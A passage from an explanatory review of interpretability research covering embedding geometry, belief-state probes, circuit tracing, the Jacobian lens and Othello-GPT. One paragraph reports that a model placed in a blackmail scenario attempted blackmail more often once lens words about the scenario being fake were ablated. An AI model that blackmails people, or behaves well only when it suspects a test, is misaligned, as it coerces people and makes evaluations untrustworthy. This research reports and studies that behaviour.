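where k is the wave's frequency and σ measures how slowly the scores fall. Slow waves are therefore the largest. The two largest varying coordinates show a plain circle, and the faster waves add ripples in other dimensions.

Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched this prediction except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia covers the wars so heavily that the years around them break the symmetry the theory assumes. The same reasoning applies to places on a map, with distance in space instead of time.

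The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer from Google, had similar shapes for months and years. Nobody has derived the result for transformers, but the similarity suggests that simple word statistics influence their internal geometry too. A circle of months is therefore not evidence that a model computes anything about the calendar. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 has such circles but cannot do calendar arithmetic, although other models do use circles to add.

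The theory leaves out context, which matters for a word like "May". A static embedding has one vector for both the month and the verb, which puts "May" out of place on the circle. Karkada and colleagues therefore excluded it when finding the circle's main directions. Gemma can use context to tell the two meanings apart, and when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer.

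### Removing the evidence about months

The circle still appears without the information from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues removed that information by editing the table of scores instead of the text. They set every score between two months to zero, as if months occurred together no more often than chance, then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months, again without "May", formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted scores.

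Other words still carried the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a smaller test, the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without information about pairs of months. This was enough to recover the order of the months. Using the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words did not work.

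Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Suppose each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is positive near the peak and negative far from it. If the time of year is the only thing connecting two words, then averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the time between their peaks. The symmetry no longer has to be an assumption, since it follows from the common cause.

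This also explains why the circle survives the deletion. The yearly wave runs through all the seasonal words, and its eigenvalue grows with their number. The deleted scores fill only 144 of the table's 625 million cells, so removing them barely affects a pattern of that size. Embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the deletion too, but smaller ones keep only the largest patterns, which fill in the missing scores.

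### Hierarchies from the same statistics

Categories nested within other categories have a different geometry, but co-occurrence can explain it in much the same way. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories, where an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They found that the co-occurrence scores of word pairs again fall roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in the tree.

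Suppose flower, tree, bird and fish have the same scores as the seasons did, so that each word scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other member of its group and 0.2 with both members of the other group. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. The patterns that separate flower from tree and bird from fish each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broad division therefore accounts for more of the variation among the words than the finer ones do.

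Nava and Wyart proved that this broad-to-fine order holds for regular trees when scores fall with distance. They also found it in static embeddings for many parts of WordNet and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Earlier work had found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as animal to bird, is nearly perpendicular to the general concept's vector. One explanation was that this lets a model change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence model has no such purpose but produced nearly the same angles, so the angles alone are not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

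A model may still use a structure that arose in this way. In the earlier experiments on cities and countries, moving Llama 3.1 8B's activation from the France direction to the Germany direction often changed its answer. Nava and Wyart studied word vectors and left out words with more than one meaning, so their results do not cover what a transformer does with these directions in context.

### What pairs of words cannot reveal

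Some sequences are partly predictable even though no single token helps predict another. For example, a source might repeatedly emit two random bits, followed by 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two bits are uncorrelated, so a table of pairwise scores would not help predict the next bit. But the first two bits of each group together determine the third. A good predictor also has to work out where in the cycle the source is.

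In one experiment by Shai and colleagues, the source that generated the tokens had 36 belief states. A belief state gives the probability of each possible hidden state of the source, given the tokens so far. Pairwise co-occurrence cannot explain why the transformer's activations tracked these beliefs.

A source with two hidden states shows how beliefs change. Imagine a weather diary whose daily entry is either "sun" or "rain". In the dry season the entry is "rain" 20% of the time, and in the wet season 80%. After each entry, the season stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes with probability 0.1. For the entry "rain", these numbers combine into a table T, which gives the probability of seeing "rain" and then moving to each season:

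| | Next season dry | Next season wet |
|---|---|---|
| Now dry | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Now wet | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

If η is the belief before the entry, the new belief is

η′ = ηT / (the sum of the entries of ηT).

A reader who gives the two seasons equal odds starts with η = (0.5, 0.5). Reading "rain" gives ηT = (0.13, 0.37), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives the new belief (0.26, 0.74). The probability that the next entry is also "rain" is 0.26 × 0.2 + 0.74 × 0.8, or about 64%. A second "rain" would raise the belief in the wet season to about 84%, and "sun" would lower it to 43%.

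In this example, a model that stored only its next prediction would look just like one that stored a belief, because the probability of "rain" is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the believed probability of the wet season. The source with 36 belief states avoids this problem, because many of those states lead to the same next prediction.

Shai and colleagues could not recover the 36 beliefs from any single layer and had to combine the activations from all the layers. The last layer has to represent only what determines the next token, so it can lose distinctions that earlier layers keep. For another source, with three hidden states, the theory predicted that the beliefs would form a fractal, and they found that fractal in a plane within the last layer's activations. It appeared gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

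Accurate prediction does not require linear storage, since Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-random-bits source perfectly without storing its beliefs linearly. They did not test whether their trained models carry out Bayesian updates or reach the same beliefs by another method.

### Several hidden variables at once

Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables, such as topic, speaker, language and mood, and has far more of them than these sources do. A belief about every combination of their values would need more dimensions than any residual stream has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a model might avoid this, using a single stream of tokens that combined five hidden processes, each needing a three-dimensional space. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but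 tracking each process separately takes only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

Small transformers came to use about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own perpendicular subspace, although nothing in the tokens marked the processes as separate. Even when the processes depended on each other in ways that separate tracking could not capture, the models learned the separate form first and added dimensions later, which improved their predictions. This learning pattern may be another reason unrelated concepts tend to have perpendicular directions, but all the evidence comes from artificial data.

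### From artificial sources to natural text

The theory is hard to test on ordinary language, mainly because nobody knows the true hidden states or the correct belief about them. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to generated text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at each token, along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The active direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

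Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone. A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs moderately well (R² = 0.49). The probe identified the active state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which had the steered model's exact probabilities.

Most of this success was possible without learning the ring. A second transformer, trained on text whose hidden state could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. It could recognise each state by the words that the steering made more likely. The first transformer's advantage over the second disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of state, where knowing the ring cannot help. This suggests that the first transformer had learned something about how the states follow one another.

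A belief about which state is current is different from the arrangement of the states, just as a guess about today's date is different from the layout of a calendar. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and found that the eight averages formed a ring. Some of this pattern could have been left over from the previous state, which was always a neighbour. Jerpelea ruled this out by using only tokens before the first change of state. The plain ring then vanished from the two main dimensions, but a circle in another plane still accounted for 38% of the variation and fitted the true order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

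Karkada and colleagues' theory could also explain this ring. Words typical of neighbouring states occur near each other more often, so the planted process also creates a symmetrical pattern of co-occurrence. Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether the transformer uses either structure.

Studies of models trained on ordinary text use more realistic data but have no correct belief to compare the model's with. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) had a language model read stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes could predict the ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without the question. Steering those activations also changed the ratings in ways predictable from their geometry. But these "beliefs" are the model's own ratings, so the experiment cannot show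 that the model weighs evidence correctly. Static embeddings can also identify the emotion in similar stories, so some of the signal could plausibly come from simple association.

Beliefs about three states fill a triangle, with certainty at the corners and mixtures inside. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for such shapes without choosing a hidden variable in advance, and found 13 groups of sparse-autoencoder features that formed a triangle or its equivalent for four states. In five of these groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. None of three random groups showed this advantage. Steering gave some support to only one of the five, which seemed to distinguish first-person from third-person text, but its steering score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36.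 Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

The evidence is clearer for numbers. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that base models represent their estimates of a number sequence's distribution along curved surfaces in activation space. It leaves open whether the result extends to ordinary language.

### Telling the explanations apart

Seasonal words occur together because they have a common cause, the time of year. An embedding that summarises their co-occurrences therefore also represents this hidden variable, even though it was learned only from statistics about pairs of words. Experiments could settle whether a model only stores which time of year each word belongs to, or also combines the evidence in a passage to estimate the time of year it describes.

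One test is to change the word order. "She left the snow for the beach" and "She left the beach for the snow" contain the same words, but she ends up in different places. Adding up the words' associations gives the same result for both sentences, while a model that updates its estimate should distinguish them. A stronger test would adapt Jerpelea's method to plant a variable that can't be detected from pairs of words, as in the source with two random bits. If a model trained on that text still represented the variable, co-occurrence could not be the reason.

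Even then, accurate prediction might not require step-by-step updating. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states. It attended mainly to a few recent tokens, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight. Evidence about a changing state soon goes out of date, so a predictor that uses only recent tokens can approximate a belief updated at every step. The researchers also gave 12 pretrained models sequences from many such sources. Predictions generally approached the optimum as the context grew, but no single algorithm matched the models in every case. Some information that probes could read in earlier layers had no effect on the output.

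Interventions can show whether a model uses a belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a model trained further to make recommendations by Bayesian reasoning. Replacing part of its activation with the average for a different belief changed its recommendations, while a random vector had almost no effect. Because of this extra training, the result does not show what text prediction alone produces. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) also measures separately whether a belief is readable and whether changing it affects the model's choices.

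The most informative experiment on a base model would use two contexts with the same likely next token but different likely tokens later on. If swapping their belief states left the next-token prediction unchanged and changed the later predictions as Bayes' rule requires, neither fixed word associations nor a stored next-token prediction could explain the result.

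## Unspoken intermediate steps and planning

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model can answer "Austin" without writing "Texas". It may have identified Texas as an intermediate step, as a person might, or it may have used a fixed association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts. Researchers can test for the intermediate step by finding the model's representation of Texas and replacing it with that of another state. If the answer depends on that step, it should change to the other state's capital.

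Researchers can test for planning in a similar way. A model writes one token at a time, but it could choose the last word of a line early and then choose words that lead up to it. If it does, changing the planned last word should also change the words before it.

### Drawing the steps for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for mapping the steps between a prompt and the model's next token. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoders described earlier each predict the output of a single MLP layer. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths a_ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

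a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

where the E and D matrices are learned and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero.

Replacing the MLP layers with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer transformer, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases.

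That gap is too large for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the local version adds the reconstruction error back at each layer, which restores the original MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. The local model gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may reach that output by different steps.

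The next stage is the attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. With attention fixed, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is a simple product,

effect = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of the paths from s to t. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", and a "capital" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, so if nothing else affects the "Austin" feature, its input is 3.2.

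Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, while the graph explains only 20% less of the behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features to make a readable diagram.

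In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is invented, so the model could not have memorised its acronym. In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to "DAG".

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress a feature's direction in that model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that the changes generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

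Some parts of the computation are missing from the graph. The method fixes the attention patterns, so it cannot explain why a head attended where it did. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph does not show what produced them. A cross-layer feature can also write directly to late layers, so the transcoder can reproduce a two-step calculation as a sum of one-step ones, in which case the graph would show fewer steps than the model takes.

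### Texas and a planned rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for the question about Dallas, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, the intermediate step, and these combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", so the model used a fixed association alongside the two-step route.

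"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planning in a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end in "habit", and adding features for "green" made it end in "green".

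These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method, with open tools for small models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

Circuit tracing requires a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train, and each graph covers only one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that takes less compute and turns any activation into a ranked list of words.

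It improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding matrix as though it came from the final layer. The logit lens works well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones, because the model's representations change from layer to layer.

The Jacobian lens corrects for this change. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, which here gives the effect of a small change in each entry of an earlier residual stream on each entry of the final one. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues average these tables:

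J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t).

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, every position t in each prompt, and every position t′ from t onwards. The lens then converts an activation h_ℓ into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

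Averaging over contexts separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in one context. Suppose a direction represents "spider". In a question about legs, increasing it slightly might raise the score of "spider" by 2 and "eight" by 3. In nine other contexts, it might raise "spider" by 2 and leave "eight" unchanged. The average effects are 2 and 0.3, so the lens labels the direction "spider". Effects at later positions matter too, because a model that has just read about a web is unlikely to write "spider" as the next token but may well write it soon.

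The layer-by-layer results can look like steps towards an answer. On one question whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but only fragments in the layers before them. The tuned lens fits a linear map that predicts the model's output from each layer. Because its training rewards early prediction of the answer, it gave "red" almost from the point where the Jacobian lens first became readable. This makes it the best of the three at predicting the next token, but poor at showing the intermediate steps.

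In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Words that are in neither the prompt nor the output appear from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, and the last layers give the next token. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

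### Replacing the unspoken step

To test whether the model uses the words the lens shows, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped one word for another inside the model. Each token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token. The researchers measured how much of each word's lens vector an activation contained, then exchanged the two amounts.

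For example, let the lens vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the one for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (5.6, 0.8, 2) is 5 times the "spider" vector plus 1 times the "ant" vector, with a remainder of (0, 0, 2). Swapping the 5 and the 1 while keeping the remainder the same gives (4, 4, 2).

Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. A similar swap worked across languages. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

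The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's most likely answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. The animal swap could also work without a second step if the lens vector for "spider" partly overlapped with the one for "eight", because exchanging spider for ant might then also exchange some "eight" for "six". But in that case, both swaps should work at the same depth.

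The researchers also tested whether lens vectors are just one of many equally good ways to change the concept. They built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then split each probe into a lens component, which is its closest match among positive sums of 25 lens vectors, and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as predicted on 90 two-step questions.

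| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The two words' lens vectors | 60% |
| The probes' lens components | 61% |
| The probes' remainders | 28% |
| The remainders, while holding the concept's lens coordinates fixed | 6% |

The lens component made up only about 10–15% of the probe's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the rest of the probe worked mainly by changing the lens coordinates in later layers. This is better evidence than a successful swap alone, because it shows that most of what a probe can detect about the concept has little influence on the answer.

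The researchers also used the lens to test for planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change in the word before the rhyme would be expected if the model had chosen the rhyme in advance, but not if it chose the rhyme only on reaching the end of the line.

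### Steps in the right order

Some questions need more than one intermediate step. A model that computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order has to find 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the network, followed by 42 at roughly 79% and 49 in the last layers.

Patching supported this order without relying on the lens. For each step, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over many sums in which that step had a particular value, then used the difference between two such averages to change the value at a single layer. Changing 21 affected the answer around 71% of the way through the model's layers, but not much earlier or later. Changing 42 worked at about 79%, and changing 49 worked only near the end.

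A further test in Sonnet 4.5 shows that later layers calculate with these numbers. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The effect of 63 depended on which number it replaced, so it was not simply pushing the model towards one associated answer.

The lens showed only part of this calculation. It showed "doubled" but never the 2 as a separate number, and swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). It did not show the first addition at all. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model apparently adds them in a form that the lens does not read, perhaps with circuits like the addition circuits described earlier.

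### One concept, several questions

If many circuits can use the same representation of "France", replacing it with the one for "China" should make the model answer for China, whatever the question is. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues made this swap in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. The model gave the right answer for China each time.

They then tried 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category. Of these, 76 (40%) succeeded, and doubling the strength of the change raised this to 101. Success varied mostly by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did.

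Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. For number words, either the model calculates with small numbers outside the part the lens captures, or it represents them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for the words. The evidence for shared, reusable representations is therefore strong for countries but much weaker for concepts in general.

### What the model can do without it

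Some tasks use the same information without depending on the lens words. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. When they asked which language it was, the model now said French. The swap also changed its answers to questions that required the language as a step:

- A famous author in the language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.
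- The word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour".
- The currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.

But when the researchers asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence they inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it. The pattern held across eight passages.

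The line-length counting described earlier shows an even clearer contrast. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, it changed the answer from "F" for "forty" to "S" for "sixty". The model can therefore use a quantity in one form to break lines and convert it to another form when a question requires it.

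The researchers also removed lens content in general by ablating the ten most active lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers. They spared any token the model was already likely to write next, so that the ablation would not simply block its answers. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

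Ablation had little effect on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. It made Sonnet 4.5 much worse at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, and the model fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. On school mathematics problems, the model did much better if it could write out its working, presumably because it could read intermediate results in its own text instead of holding them internally.

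Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. They acknowledge that the boundary is hard to predict. For example, performance fell sharply on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions that also test knowledge.

Even in ordinary prediction, the ablation sometimes removed a useful inference. In one passage, the prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the lens content, the model still wrote fluently. But it predicted what usually follows in such texts rather than what this passage implied, which is close to the difference between fixed association and inference from context.

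### What the base model already has

Most of these experiments used models already trained as assistants, but Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also compared one assistant with its base model and found meaningful lens words in both. They conclude that training a model to predict text is enough to produce the structure, and that later training gives it the assistant's point of view.

In one comparison, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and added, "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the assistant's lens contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's lens contained "pain", "now" and "feels", the same words as for a safe dose. When a user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help, both models wrote sympathetic replies. But while the models were still processing the message, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the assistant's lens than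 in the base model's.

In another test, the models were told to copy a sentence without thinking about something unrelated, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept appeared in both models. In the assistant, the word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the base model. The researchers suggest that the assistant may be registering its failure, but they have not shown that the failure causes the word to appear.

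These comparisons involved reading representations but not swapping them. They show that the base model already has representations in this form, but they are weaker evidence that it uses them to reason as the assistants do.

### A replication on an open model

Anthropic also invited comments from outside researchers. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects these comments and includes a replication by Neel Nanda's group on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The group built a lens from only 25 prompts and successfully repeated the tests on multilingual questions and typing errors.

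The results for two-step facts were less favourable. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. Nanda offers a simple explanation. A model might represent Paris roughly as

Paris ≈ France + "is a capital".

The model could then work out in parallel that the answer concerns France and that it must be a capital, and add the two. Swapping France for another country would change the answer even though the model took no second step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers, but suspects that the questions put to Qwen were too easy to rule it out.

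Attempts to replicate the rhyme-planning and arithmetic results on Qwen failed. Nanda says the cause could be mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. The causal evidence for planned rhymes described here comes from Anthropic's own models.

Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have some form of working memory for intermediate results, and finds the two-step, rhyme and arithmetic experiments on Claude the most persuasive. The reason to expect such a memory is that a model processing "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" before the text shows whether sport will be relevant. If many circuits can write "basketball" and many others can use it, they work best when they share one direction for it. That direction is plausibly related to the one for outputting "basketball", because outputting the word is one of those uses.

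Nanda is more cautious about experiments in which the model writes a long answer after an intervention. In one, Sonnet 4.5 was given the blackmail scenario described earlier, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When a set of these words was ablated, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 responses. The intervention may have removed an unspoken judgement that the scenario was artificial, but it may also have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which would change the rest of its reasoning.

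Another new finding from the Qwen experiments was that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Subtracting these tokens' directions made Qwen less likely to recognise jokes and wordplay, and in one example it replied with nutritional advice. The tokens may represent a decision to look for another meaning, but Nanda calls the results preliminary and notes that the subtraction may simply have disrupted the model.

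The other comments concern the "global workspace" in the paper's title. The term comes from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised brain processes share information through a common system. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see a close functional similarity but note that a transformer lacks the brain's feedback loops. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, point out that nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of specialised modules that a workspace could connect. They also say that the findings "point strongly away" from the view of language models as stochastic parrots. The swaps support that narrower conclusion but do not settle anything about consciousness.

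### What the lens misses

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts whose names span several. In the blackmail scenario, it showed "black" rather than "blackmail". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues partly solved this by averaging activations from many passages that stop just before a given word, which produces a direction for that word. Replacing the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, however, this method sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer.

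Typically about 25 lens vectors are active at once, many of them related words for the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at any point. The lens components also account for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The rest includes grammar, formatting and the position in a line, which the model needs in order to write at all. Something important could therefore be happening even when the lens reading is blank or harmless. A behaviour that training has made automatic, for example, might not appear in the lens.

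Some readings are also hard to interpret, and the researchers do not know whether these are noise or concepts without a single-token name. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens did.

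A more basic problem, which better averages will not solve, is that the lens lists words without showing how they relate. It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them.

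## Do models track the state of the world? Board games, maps and timelines

Board games are a good place to look for a world model, an internal representation of the state of what the text describes, which the model uses to predict. Legal moves in chess depend on where the pieces stand, not just which ones are left, so a model needs information about their positions to predict legal moves. Researchers also know the exact state of a game after every move, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

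### A board the model never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of other discs, some of which may have flipped several times.

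In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. Each token named one of the 60 squares on which players can place a disc. The model was not given the board, the disc colours or the rules. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 tournament games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model.

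The model cannot have done this by memorising games. The researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. When tested on games with that opening, this version still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer of the model trained on random games, nonlinear probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with more than 25% for a network with random weights. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

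To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's reading of one square changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per board, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The model could not have memorized the legal moves for those boards, because they never occur in training.

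### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they looked for the wrong property. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

c = p × s.

A linear probe can add p and s but not multiply them. If the model stores s, a probe that uses it to read colour will be right on Black's turns and wrong on White's.

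In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested linear probes on the random-game model. Probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were 62–75% accurate, depending on the layer. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" rose from 91% accuracy in the earliest layer to 99.6% in a late one. The model linearly represents whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, which determines the legal moves.

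Those directions also made the interventions simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream changed the predictions to match the altered board, with 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" vector removed a disc, with 0.02 errors.

Attention heads in the model's first layer copy earlier moves to the current position, after which a linear probe can tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" directions. The model also has a direction for discs that have just flipped. Subtracting this direction for a flipped disc mostly changed the predictions as expected, though with more errors (0.49).

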